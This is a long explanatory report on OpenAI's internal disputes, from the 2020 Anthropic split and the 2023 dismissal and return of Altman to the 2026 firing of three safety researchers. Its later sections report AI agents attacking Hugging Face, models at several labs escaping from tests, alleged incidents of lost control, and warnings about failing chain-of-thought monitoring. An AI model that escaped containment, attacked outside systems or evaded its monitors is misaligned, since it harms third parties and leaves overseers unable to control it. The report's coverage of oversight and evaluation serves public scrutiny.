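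The veto would have protected the public if the team used it wisely, and it would also have given Amodei power over the company's income. OpenAI's managers suspected that he was using safety to gain authority. One former colleague recalled that he presented his opinions as the safer and more ethical ones, so that anyone who disagreed seemed not to care about safety. By then Amodei didn't trust the managers, and he believed that without the veto they would overrule any precaution that cost them money.

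In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting companies that improve the world by selling products with companies that do safety research and address AI's dangers. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo dates from the time of the split and describes a real disagreement over what an AI company is for, though Amodei was already about to start his own when he wrote it.

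The seven announced their resignations at a staff meeting in December 2020. Clark had just typed that he loved everyone when OpenAI removed the group from the call and locked their computers. The two sides had already negotiated terms in talks the departing group called "The Divorce". OpenAI gave the founders a few weeks to invite its employees to join them, after which Anthropic could not recruit from OpenAI for a year. Hagey and Jin count nearly a dozen people who went with the Amodeis.

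Anthropic's founders first wanted to call their company Sparrow Systems, after a fable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which sparrows look for an owl to help them before working out how to control it. They planned a laboratory of about 50 people. Anthropic now employs thousands, and a company with such large computing bills can hardly be three-quarters devoted to the public good in the sense Amodei used in his memo. Its growth weakens the claim that his group left to escape commercial pressure, but is less relevant to whether they were right to distrust Altman.

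OpenAI's structure gave Amodei no way to settle that question from inside. Unlike Musk, he had no seat on the board, although Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had been a director. Amodei could complain to the directors, who had power over Altman, but could not vote with them.

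## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. Ilya Sutskever brought complaints about Altman to the other directors and, unlike Amodei three years earlier, had a vote on the board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, supplied much of his evidence. Both later testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

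### Four votes out of six

The board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who chaired it, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Three more directors had left earlier that year. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, but it didn't seem feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. He said this in an October 2025 deposition (sworn questioning by lawyers before a trial). The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces parts of it.

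The departures made a majority possible, but if one of the other four directors had sided with Altman and Brockman, the vote would have been tied at three each. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November all four signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive.

### The five days

The board said on Friday that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, which had hindered its ability to do its job, as Fortune (2023) reported. The board gave no examples. It also took Brockman off the board, and he resigned as president the same day.

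Soon afterwards, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would defeat its mission. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her answer had a legal logic, because the nonprofit's duty was to humanity rather than the business. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but didn't think OpenAI was in them.

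That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever testified that he was on a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks soon ended. He opposed the merger and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. He didn't know which side had made the first approach, though press reports at the time said the board had.

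Meanwhile, Murati was trying to rehire Altman. The two exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and these became exhibits at the trial. When he asked how things were going with the directors, she replied, "Directionally very bad." He offered to walk away if that would help. She also told him that the directors were about to replace her with a "rando twitch guy". She meant Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became the second interim chief executive in three days.

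On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there, and Microsoft offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. Employees sent the board a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. More than 750 people signed it, by Field's count, and Good Morning America put the workforce at about 800. Murati's signature came first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

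The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither got his board seat back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up theirs. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. In December, OpenAI (2023) announced that Taylor and Summers had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the review ended.

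### Why a board with full legal power lost

The directors could choose who ran OpenAI, but they couldn't make employees stay. An engineer who resigns alone loses colleagues, salary and shares, and the company carries on. If nearly everyone moves to the same new employer, they keep their colleagues, and the shares they give up may soon be worth very little. Employees could see from the letter how many others were ready to leave, so signing became safer as more people signed.

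Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. If Altman had started a new company, he would have needed time to find money and computing power. Microsoft had both, along with rights to OpenAI's technology, and it promised to match employees' pay. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024), but had no vote on the board, so it couldn't overrule the dismissal. It could, however, hire the staff and leave the directors with almost no one to run the company. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, testified that Nadella described Microsoft at the time as "below them, above them, around them". She found this terrifying, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

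Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors were about to buy shares from them in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale could have collapsed if Altman had stayed away, and it went ahead after he returned. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* noted that the dismissal coincided with this sale. It also reported McCauley's testimony that the board gave way after employees began to side with Altman and Microsoft pushed to undo the decision.

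Some people signed the staff letter for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, an OpenAI safety researcher, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* quotes her saying that Altman's return seemed the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. Sutskever testified that he was not worried that weekend about losing his own shares, though his lawyer told him not to say what they were worth.

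The directors made things worse by explaining so little. In a second statement on Sunday, they said that Altman's lack of transparency had kept them from supervising the company properly, but again they gave no example. Employees knew Altman and had to decide whether to side with him without being able to assess the accusation, and investors and customers were no better informed.

Murati could have helped explain the decision, because she had provided so much of the evidence behind it. Toner testified that Murati was "totally uninterested" in telling her staff that she had done so. According to Field, Toner said that Murati was watching to see where the wind blew and "didn’t realize that she was the wind". Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to make the decision look legitimate and did not see that her own support would do that.

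Murati, however, said under oath that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a trustworthy process. The two accounts can both be true if Murati wanted the directors to restrain Altman and was shocked when they dismissed him. But the directors had made her his replacement without making sure she would defend the decision.

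Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". He later said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. When he changed sides, three of the four remaining directors still supported the dismissal, which was a legal majority. But he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and its researchers knew and respected him. After he signed the letter, nobody of comparable standing inside the company was defending the board.

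### What the directors held against Altman

Fortune (2026) reported Toner's testimony that the directors removed Altman because of "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single cause. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. One starting point was a conversation in which Sutskever told Toner about his concerns.

The independent directors then asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had told them, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which has not been published.

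The memo's evidence is weaker than its length suggests. Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Murati. One section, on Amodei's last months at OpenAI, criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's demand to run all research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever hadn't spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, and said it hadn't occurred to him to do so. The memo suggested that the directors talk to some of them, but he didn't know whether they had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

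Murati had made some of these complaints to Altman directly. In a written assessment she gave him in September 2022, she complained of "constant panic" around projects and of priorities that kept changing, and asked him to bring concerns to her first so that she wouldn't hear them from others. The assessment is useful evidence because she wrote it for him more than a year before the dismissal, when she had no lawsuit or competing company to think about.

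Murati's part in the dismissal is disputed. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that she had approached the board with concerns about Altman, according to a post by its reporter Mike Isaac (mikeisaac, 2024). She told staff that directors had come to her and she had only answered them. Sutskever later testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

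Toner, one of the directors, learned that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT when she saw screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Zilis testified that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of notice. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview and did not foresee its success, so Altman may not have thought the launch important enough to raise with the board. Even if he wasn't being dishonest, the directors had reason to wonder what else they hadn't been told.

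The main allegations rest on evidence of very different quality.

| Allegation | Source | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altman falsely told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a model from safety review | Murati, about her own conversation with him | Sworn and first-hand |
| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever | Sworn and partly first-hand, though he inferred that Altman was lying |
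| Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board | McCauley, who knew what she wanted | Sworn, but the conversation was between two other people |
| Altman did not tell the board before ChatGPT's launch | Toner and Zilis, directors at the time | Sworn and first-hand |
| Altman was not open about owning OpenAI's start-up investment fund | Field, on the reasons behind the dismissal | Reported |
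| The start-up investor Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Sutskever's memo, from Murati, who had heard it from another executive | Third-hand and disputed: Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham denies that it fired him |

Altman denied at the trial that he had misled people in business.

### Was the dispute about safety or pace?

In October 2023, a month before the dismissal, Toner publicly disagreed with OpenAI about the pace of releases while serving on its board. In a paper written with two colleagues, she compared OpenAI with Anthropic, praised Anthropic for holding back its Claude model, and suggested that the release of ChatGPT had encouraged other companies to cut corners.

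The directors split differently over Toner's paper than they later did over Altman. Sutskever, who cared a great deal about the dangers of AI, thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it. He discussed removing Toner with Altman and at one point supported the idea. Weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman, for reasons other than her view of ChatGPT. McCauley also had a different complaint, about what Altman told another director while trying to get Toner off the board.

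OpenAI's lawyer suggested in the deposition that Toner had ties to Anthropic. She had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband. Toner's support for the merger, if Sutskever remembers it correctly, is consistent with a preference for Anthropic. Such a preference doesn't explain why three other directors, including one who firmly opposed the merger, also voted to dismiss Altman.

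The best evidence of a dispute over safety is Murati's sworn testimony about OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. She said Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need the board's review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing The New Yorker. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and found that Kwon's account didn't match Altman's.

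Murati knows first-hand what Altman and Kwon each told her, but not what Kwon had told Altman. Altman could have misunderstood or exaggerated legal advice rather than made it up. Sutskever put the incident in his memo without asking Kwon about it. At his deposition, he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

Microsoft had also released a version of GPT-4 in India, through its search engine Bing, before the safety board evaluated it. Campbell testified that the model posed no great risk but that OpenAI needed to set a precedent while the stakes were low. Business Insider's account of McCauley's testimony treats GPT-4 Turbo and a launch in India as one incident, but TechCrunch's report suggests that they were separate and that Microsoft was responsible for the one in India.

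Sutskever connected Altman's character with the dangers of AI. He said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. He had also told a director that Altman shouldn't have "his finger on the button", according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of The New Yorker's investigation. During the weekend of the dismissal, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi". Her text is particularly strong evidence because she wrote it at the time, to Altman himself. These remarks show a fear of what an untrustworthy person might do with very powerful AI, but someone with that fear could still be content with how fast OpenAI was building it.

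When Shear took over, he wrote on X that he had first asked why the board removed Altman, and that it had not done so over any specific disagreement on safety. Two months earlier, he had argued that AI development should slow down a great deal, so he had no obvious motive to hide a safety dispute. Murati likewise testified that her concerns were "completely management related". Altman is not known to have refused a request from any director to delay a particular model.

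### The case for Altman

WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

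WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting hastily, without making a full inquiry, notifying important partners or letting Altman answer their concerns. It found that they had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen the upheaval. It concluded that they had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale's conclusion that the board didn't have to dismiss Altman leaves open whether he had been honest, since a board may dismiss a chief executive simply because it has lost confidence in him. The firm also concluded that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons, including the charge about candour. Taylor said that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

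OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't see which allegations WilmerHale tested or what it concluded about them. Zilis testified that her biggest worry about the aftermath was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Directors who got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back also supervised the review, and the staff letter had suggested Taylor as a new director. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge.

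Two witnesses at the trial defended Altman's honesty. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about his financial conflicts of interest and had sent the board a note listing them before it updated its policy, The Standard reported. Their testimony is evidence of how Altman treated them, not of how he treated Murati, and Taylor joined the board only after the events in dispute. Achiam worked for OpenAI, while several of the witnesses against Altman had left the company, and Murati and Sutskever had founded competitors.

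Altman's own testimony added little. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was honest, he said, "I believe so," and then changed his answer to yes. When asked about former colleagues' testimony about him, he repeatedly said he hadn't seen it, according to Engadget.

OpenAI's lawyers also pointed to the staff letter. It shows that nearly the whole company preferred Altman's return to what the board was offering, which is a serious argument that the dismissal was a mistake. But it is poor evidence about his candour, because most employees had never sat in a board meeting with him, and in the letter they attacked the process the directors had followed. Murati signed it first, though *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she later swore that by that autumn he was "not always" honest with her.

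### Whether distrust and safety can be separated

Distrust explains the dismissal best. All four directors who voted for it believed they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, though they disagreed about Toner's paper and about Anthropic. WilmerHale also concluded that distrust motivated them, even though the new board that commissioned its review supported Altman. Money helps explain why Altman came back, but there is no sign that it motivated the dismissal. The legal structure let the four directors remove him without asking investors, but it gave them no leverage over the staff.

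Safety is harder to rule out as a reason for the removal, because some of the alleged falsehoods were about safety procedures. The directors could have disagreed with Altman about safety without doubting his word, for example if he had told them openly that GPT-4 Turbo would skip the safety review because he thought the risk was small. Other alleged falsehoods were about a director's intentions and the running of the research team, and these would hardly have mattered to the directors if they had cared only about safety.

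The directors had a particular reason to care about honesty, however. OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to oversee the business on the public's behalf, and it depended on the chief executive for most of its information. McCauley testified that the directors didn't trust what they were hearing enough to make informed decisions. A board in that position may be unable to tell whether a product is dangerous. The directors could therefore be right that they were no longer able to do their job of keeping OpenAI safe, even if WilmerHale was also right that they had no specific safety concern.

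## OpenAI's staff against its leadership since 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees brought Sam Altman back by threatening to leave together. Since then, some of them have fought the leadership's decisions by resigning, confronting executives, signing petitions, funding a rival political campaign and publishing open letters. They have mostly won disputes over the company's politics and employment terms, but have mostly lost when they asked for computing power or more careful testing.

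### The Superalignment team and its computing power

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The team needed a lot of computing power because it experimented on large models. In its first major study, that December, it trained a strong model on the answers of a much weaker one. The weak model stood in for human supervisors, who may one day have to judge work they couldn't do themselves. The strong model often did better than the weak one, though not as well as when it was trained on correct answers.

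Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He also indicated that OpenAI had not given his team the computing power it had promised because the company was concentrating on new products, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, a few days after the two men announced their departures, although The Hindu presents the dissolution as the reason they left. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence.

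Leike ran the team, so he knew how much computing power it was getting, and he complained before he joined a competitor. But OpenAI had promised less than many people assumed. It had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so if its total grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of the new total.

In August 2024 Altman restated the pledge as at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. "Safety" covers much more than the research Leike's team did, so a company could count pre-launch product tests that it would have to run anyway. Neither version of the pledge gave outsiders a way to check it.

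Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who announced her departure soon after Leike's, suggested that OpenAI was sowing division among its teams. If she was right, dissatisfied employees would have found it harder to act together. Many safety staff left one at a time.

### The exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which can be worth far more than their salaries. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and its documents let it cancel equity they had already earned if they refused.

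Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected refusing to cost him most of his family's wealth. When the terms became public, Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI removed both clauses the same month. Altman later said he wanted employees to be able to "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so", The Decoder reported.

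The staff won quickly and almost completely. The terms affected everybody at OpenAI, including people with no strong views on safety, and were hard to defend in public. Dropping them didn't take anything away from any product or research project.

The old clauses also make it harder to tell whether people who left OpenAI before May 2024 without criticizing it were content or protecting their shares.

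### The revolt over Brockman's donation

Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. They gave $25 million in 2025. According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, the group told The New York Times in February 2026 that the remaining $25 million would arrive by the end of March.

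OpenAI employees criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. They had no formal say in how Brockman spent his own money, so they pressed the company to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. Some of them raised this with Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief, at a tense meeting in May, which one employee described to Transformer. Staff were also unhappy with some of OpenAI's lobbying, including its support for the Illinois liability bill. OpenAI withdrew that support within weeks.

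On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a statement the company was about to publish, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had never given money to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and promised to be open about it if that changed. It also criticised "astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as ordinary people's spontaneous opinions.

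Some employees welcomed the statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, pointed out that staff could now show congressional aides a page stating that no outside group spoke for OpenAI.

Transformer soon published evidence that the separation was less complete than the statement suggested. It cited Lehane's part in setting up the network and Nathan Leamer's disputed text message naming OpenAI as a funder. An OpenAI spokesperson had said the company had not provided "any support" to the network, which is hard to reconcile with Lehane's advice unless he gave it privately. Lehane told reporters that he had advised Brockman on political spending only in very general terms, and that OpenAI did not much like the group's tactics.

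Those tactics included astroturfing. The employees had persuaded OpenAI to condemn the practice publicly, but that didn't stop a network that OpenAI's president had helped fund from using it. Days after OpenAI's statement, Leamer's group, Build American AI, admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there. He said that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The message became public on 30 September, when The New York Times published it.

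In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. The sum was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given to Leading the Future, but the pledge showed how strongly the employees felt, and candidates could see from it that OpenAI's president did not speak for everyone at the company.

Semafor, which published Lovely's article, credited the employees with forcing Brockman to back down. Brockman's message is the best evidence for this, because the only reason he gives in it is the effect on the company and its staff. The Guardrails Alliance also credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it has an interest in claiming a victory.

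Brockman also had his own doubts, saying in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the super PAC's spending decisions. The second payment had missed its deadline at the end of March, weeks before the meeting with Lehane. He may already have been hesitating, or just slow to pay. Staff pressure probably led him to decide against paying, but it didn't change how Leading the Future used the first $25 million.

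### Brockman's growing role

Brockman gained authority inside OpenAI during the same months. The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner* describes him as, in effect, the company's day-to-day operational leader. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported in November that he had called Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, in August to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending after eight months in the job. Her removal shows that he could end a senior executive's career at OpenAI, but it is not evidence about his views on safety, because her work was commercial.

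Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July as the company was merging its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) called his exit the latest in a long line of safety departures and disbanded teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) gives no reason in Heidecke's own words. He may have objected to the merger, lost his position because of it or wanted to leave anyway. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face cannot have been the cause, because it was only beginning when the news of his departure appeared on 11 July.

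Merging safety and research teams can help safety if it brings safety researchers into decisions about a model while it is still in training. It also makes it harder for research leaders to treat danger as another department's problem. But the executives responsible for making models more capable then also manage the people whose job includes objecting. In 2020 Dario Amodei asked OpenAI for the opposite, a safety team strong enough to stop a release.

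The merger also affects the old question of how to allocate computing power. Brockman told a Bloomberg podcast in September that this was the hardest problem at OpenAI and that he left most of it to others. He said that Pachocki or Mark Chen, the chief research officer, decides where the research share goes, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). Safety researchers who want more computing power must therefore persuade the people who also run the main research programme.

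OpenAI employees told The New York Times that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*). The article also reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face to warn that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures.

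The reporters saw these emails, which makes them better evidence than someone's memory of a conversation after the attack. The emails show executives choosing the release schedule over a specific request from staff. They do not prove that Brockman himself rejected the warning, or that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have stopped the attack. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests, so weak containment was not unique to OpenAI.

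Brockman disputes that OpenAI has a cultural problem. He told Bloomberg's podcast that the company was founded out of concern about AI's risks and that this concern was still "absolutely" prevalent in its culture. In August, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window*, he said the departures were not "atypical" and drew attention because OpenAI was so much in the spotlight. Many fast-growing companies do lose executives with little press coverage. His explanation is less persuasive for safety staff, because OpenAI has lost several leaders of its safety work, and at least one of them, Leike, said that work was the reason he left.

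### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, put the total at 1,386 signatures, including her own, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier companies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI. It also credits Wang with coining "pacing", the word that Amodei and Altman later took up.

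The letter was a request to the government, and its 394 signatories threatened nobody. In 2023, by contrast, nearly all employees signed a letter telling the board that they would leave if it did not give in. The 394 were a minority of a company that had grown to several times its 2023 size. But their request might cost them money, since a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, whereas the 2023 signatories had shares to protect.

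OpenAI's leaders adopted much of the same position within two months. The company called for national safety rules, and Altman endorsed pacing. Exame wrote in mid-September that in the preceding weeks OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed a call for a slowdown.

The employees probably deserve part of the credit, because they had shown their leaders that supporting a slowdown would be popular with many of the researchers the leaders most needed to keep. But the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the leaders as well as their staff, and Brockman told Bloomberg that old personal relationships had made it possible for the rival companies to coordinate.

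Agreeing was also fairly easy for OpenAI, because asking for government action commits a company to little until the government acts, and President Trump had rejected AI guardrails.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Wang and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. All three had been working on ways to restrain OpenAI or let outsiders examine it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. The two men had led the writing of a paper on chain-of-thought monitoring with researchers from several companies. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

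The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had parted ways with three people, whom the company would not name. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". A week later, the three published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back model releases, and to two advisory groups. They wanted to respond to several versions of events circulating inside the company.

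| Accusation or rumour | The researchers' answer | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| They told The Information that OpenAI's new Astra model was harder to monitor | They did not, and they don't know who did. The article damaged their own efforts to agree limits with other companies | The Information, which protects its sources |
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | Talking to METR was his job. The investigation had no precedent, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing | OpenAI and METR, which declined to comment |
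| Balesni talked too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior executives knew about his work. He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material | The directors and executives concerned |
| Wang read an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | OpenAI, from its IT records |
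| Somebody improperly shared a memo written for the board | Nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them, and they believe it rests on a mistaken assumption | OpenAI |

Korbak, one of the three, wrote that the head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the company gave him a reason only verbally, with no details of what he had told METR or when. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

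Their letter ended with three recommendations. First, OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and not use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. Second, as long as it relies on monitoring to keep its models safe, it should avoid any development that makes them harder to monitor. Third, it should let safety researchers talk openly with outside experts and put in writing what they may share.

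OpenAI answered the next day with its statement about a wider breach of trust. According to Financial Express, it also said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, which implies that it didn't regard these as good-faith mistakes. A spokesperson told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and that not all the violations involved the outside evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, which carried NPR's report, adds that an internal memo had "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

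The three had sent their letter to the bodies that oversee safety, asking them to look into management's decision. But the public reply was a note from the management they were disputing, OpenAI's research leaders, who had also been responsible for the safety staff since the July merger.

### What outsiders can't verify

OpenAI has not said which policies the three broke, what information they shared or whether anybody was harmed. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company's description would fit anything from a pretext for removing whistleblowers to a violation that would force any employer to act. He also accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for keeping the details private, even if it acted properly.

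Much of the disagreement is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI insists that they were, while the three say they followed the norms of the time and that policies for the METR investigation were still changing. They could have followed those norms and still broken a written rule that nobody had been enforcing. But if OpenAI really agrees strongly with a letter that asks it to clarify its rules on outside work, it can hardly maintain that those rules were perfectly clear. It could still be right about other rules, such as those on access to email.

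The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it had tolerated a lot of criticism. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that it let him say so. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Hundreds of colleagues had signed the July letter, and Wolfe had openly criticised a cause that Brockman funded. So speaking out was not enough to get someone dismissed. But OpenAI may have become much stricter about sharing evidence with outsiders, even while it tolerated criticism.

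The evidence supporting the researchers is mostly circumstantial. OpenAI dismissed three people at the same time for apparently different offences, and their most obvious connection was their safety work. A single investigation, perhaps into a leak, could also have uncovered three separate violations.

OpenAI had done something similar in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on it, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it wasn't clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI had told him exactly which action got him fired, and that its real objection was that he had taken security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz finds this credible, and suggests that OpenAI may have explained so little in 2026 because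 its explanation to Aschenbrenner had made it look worse.

A company can also have both a genuine reason and a bad motive for firing someone. Suppose ten employees share documents with an evaluator a little too freely, and the company dismisses only the one who has been complaining. That employee did break the rules, but the dismissal is still retaliation. An outsider could detect this only by knowing how OpenAI treated other people who broke the same rules.

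Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to say less to outsiders. Mowshowitz noticed that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the case, though they might have stayed quiet on a lawyer's advice rather than out of fear.

### The outside evaluators arrive

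The three researchers' most specific fear was that OpenAI would stop working with METR, and so far it hasn't. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. California's lawsuit the same week alleged 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, one on alignment and one on monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

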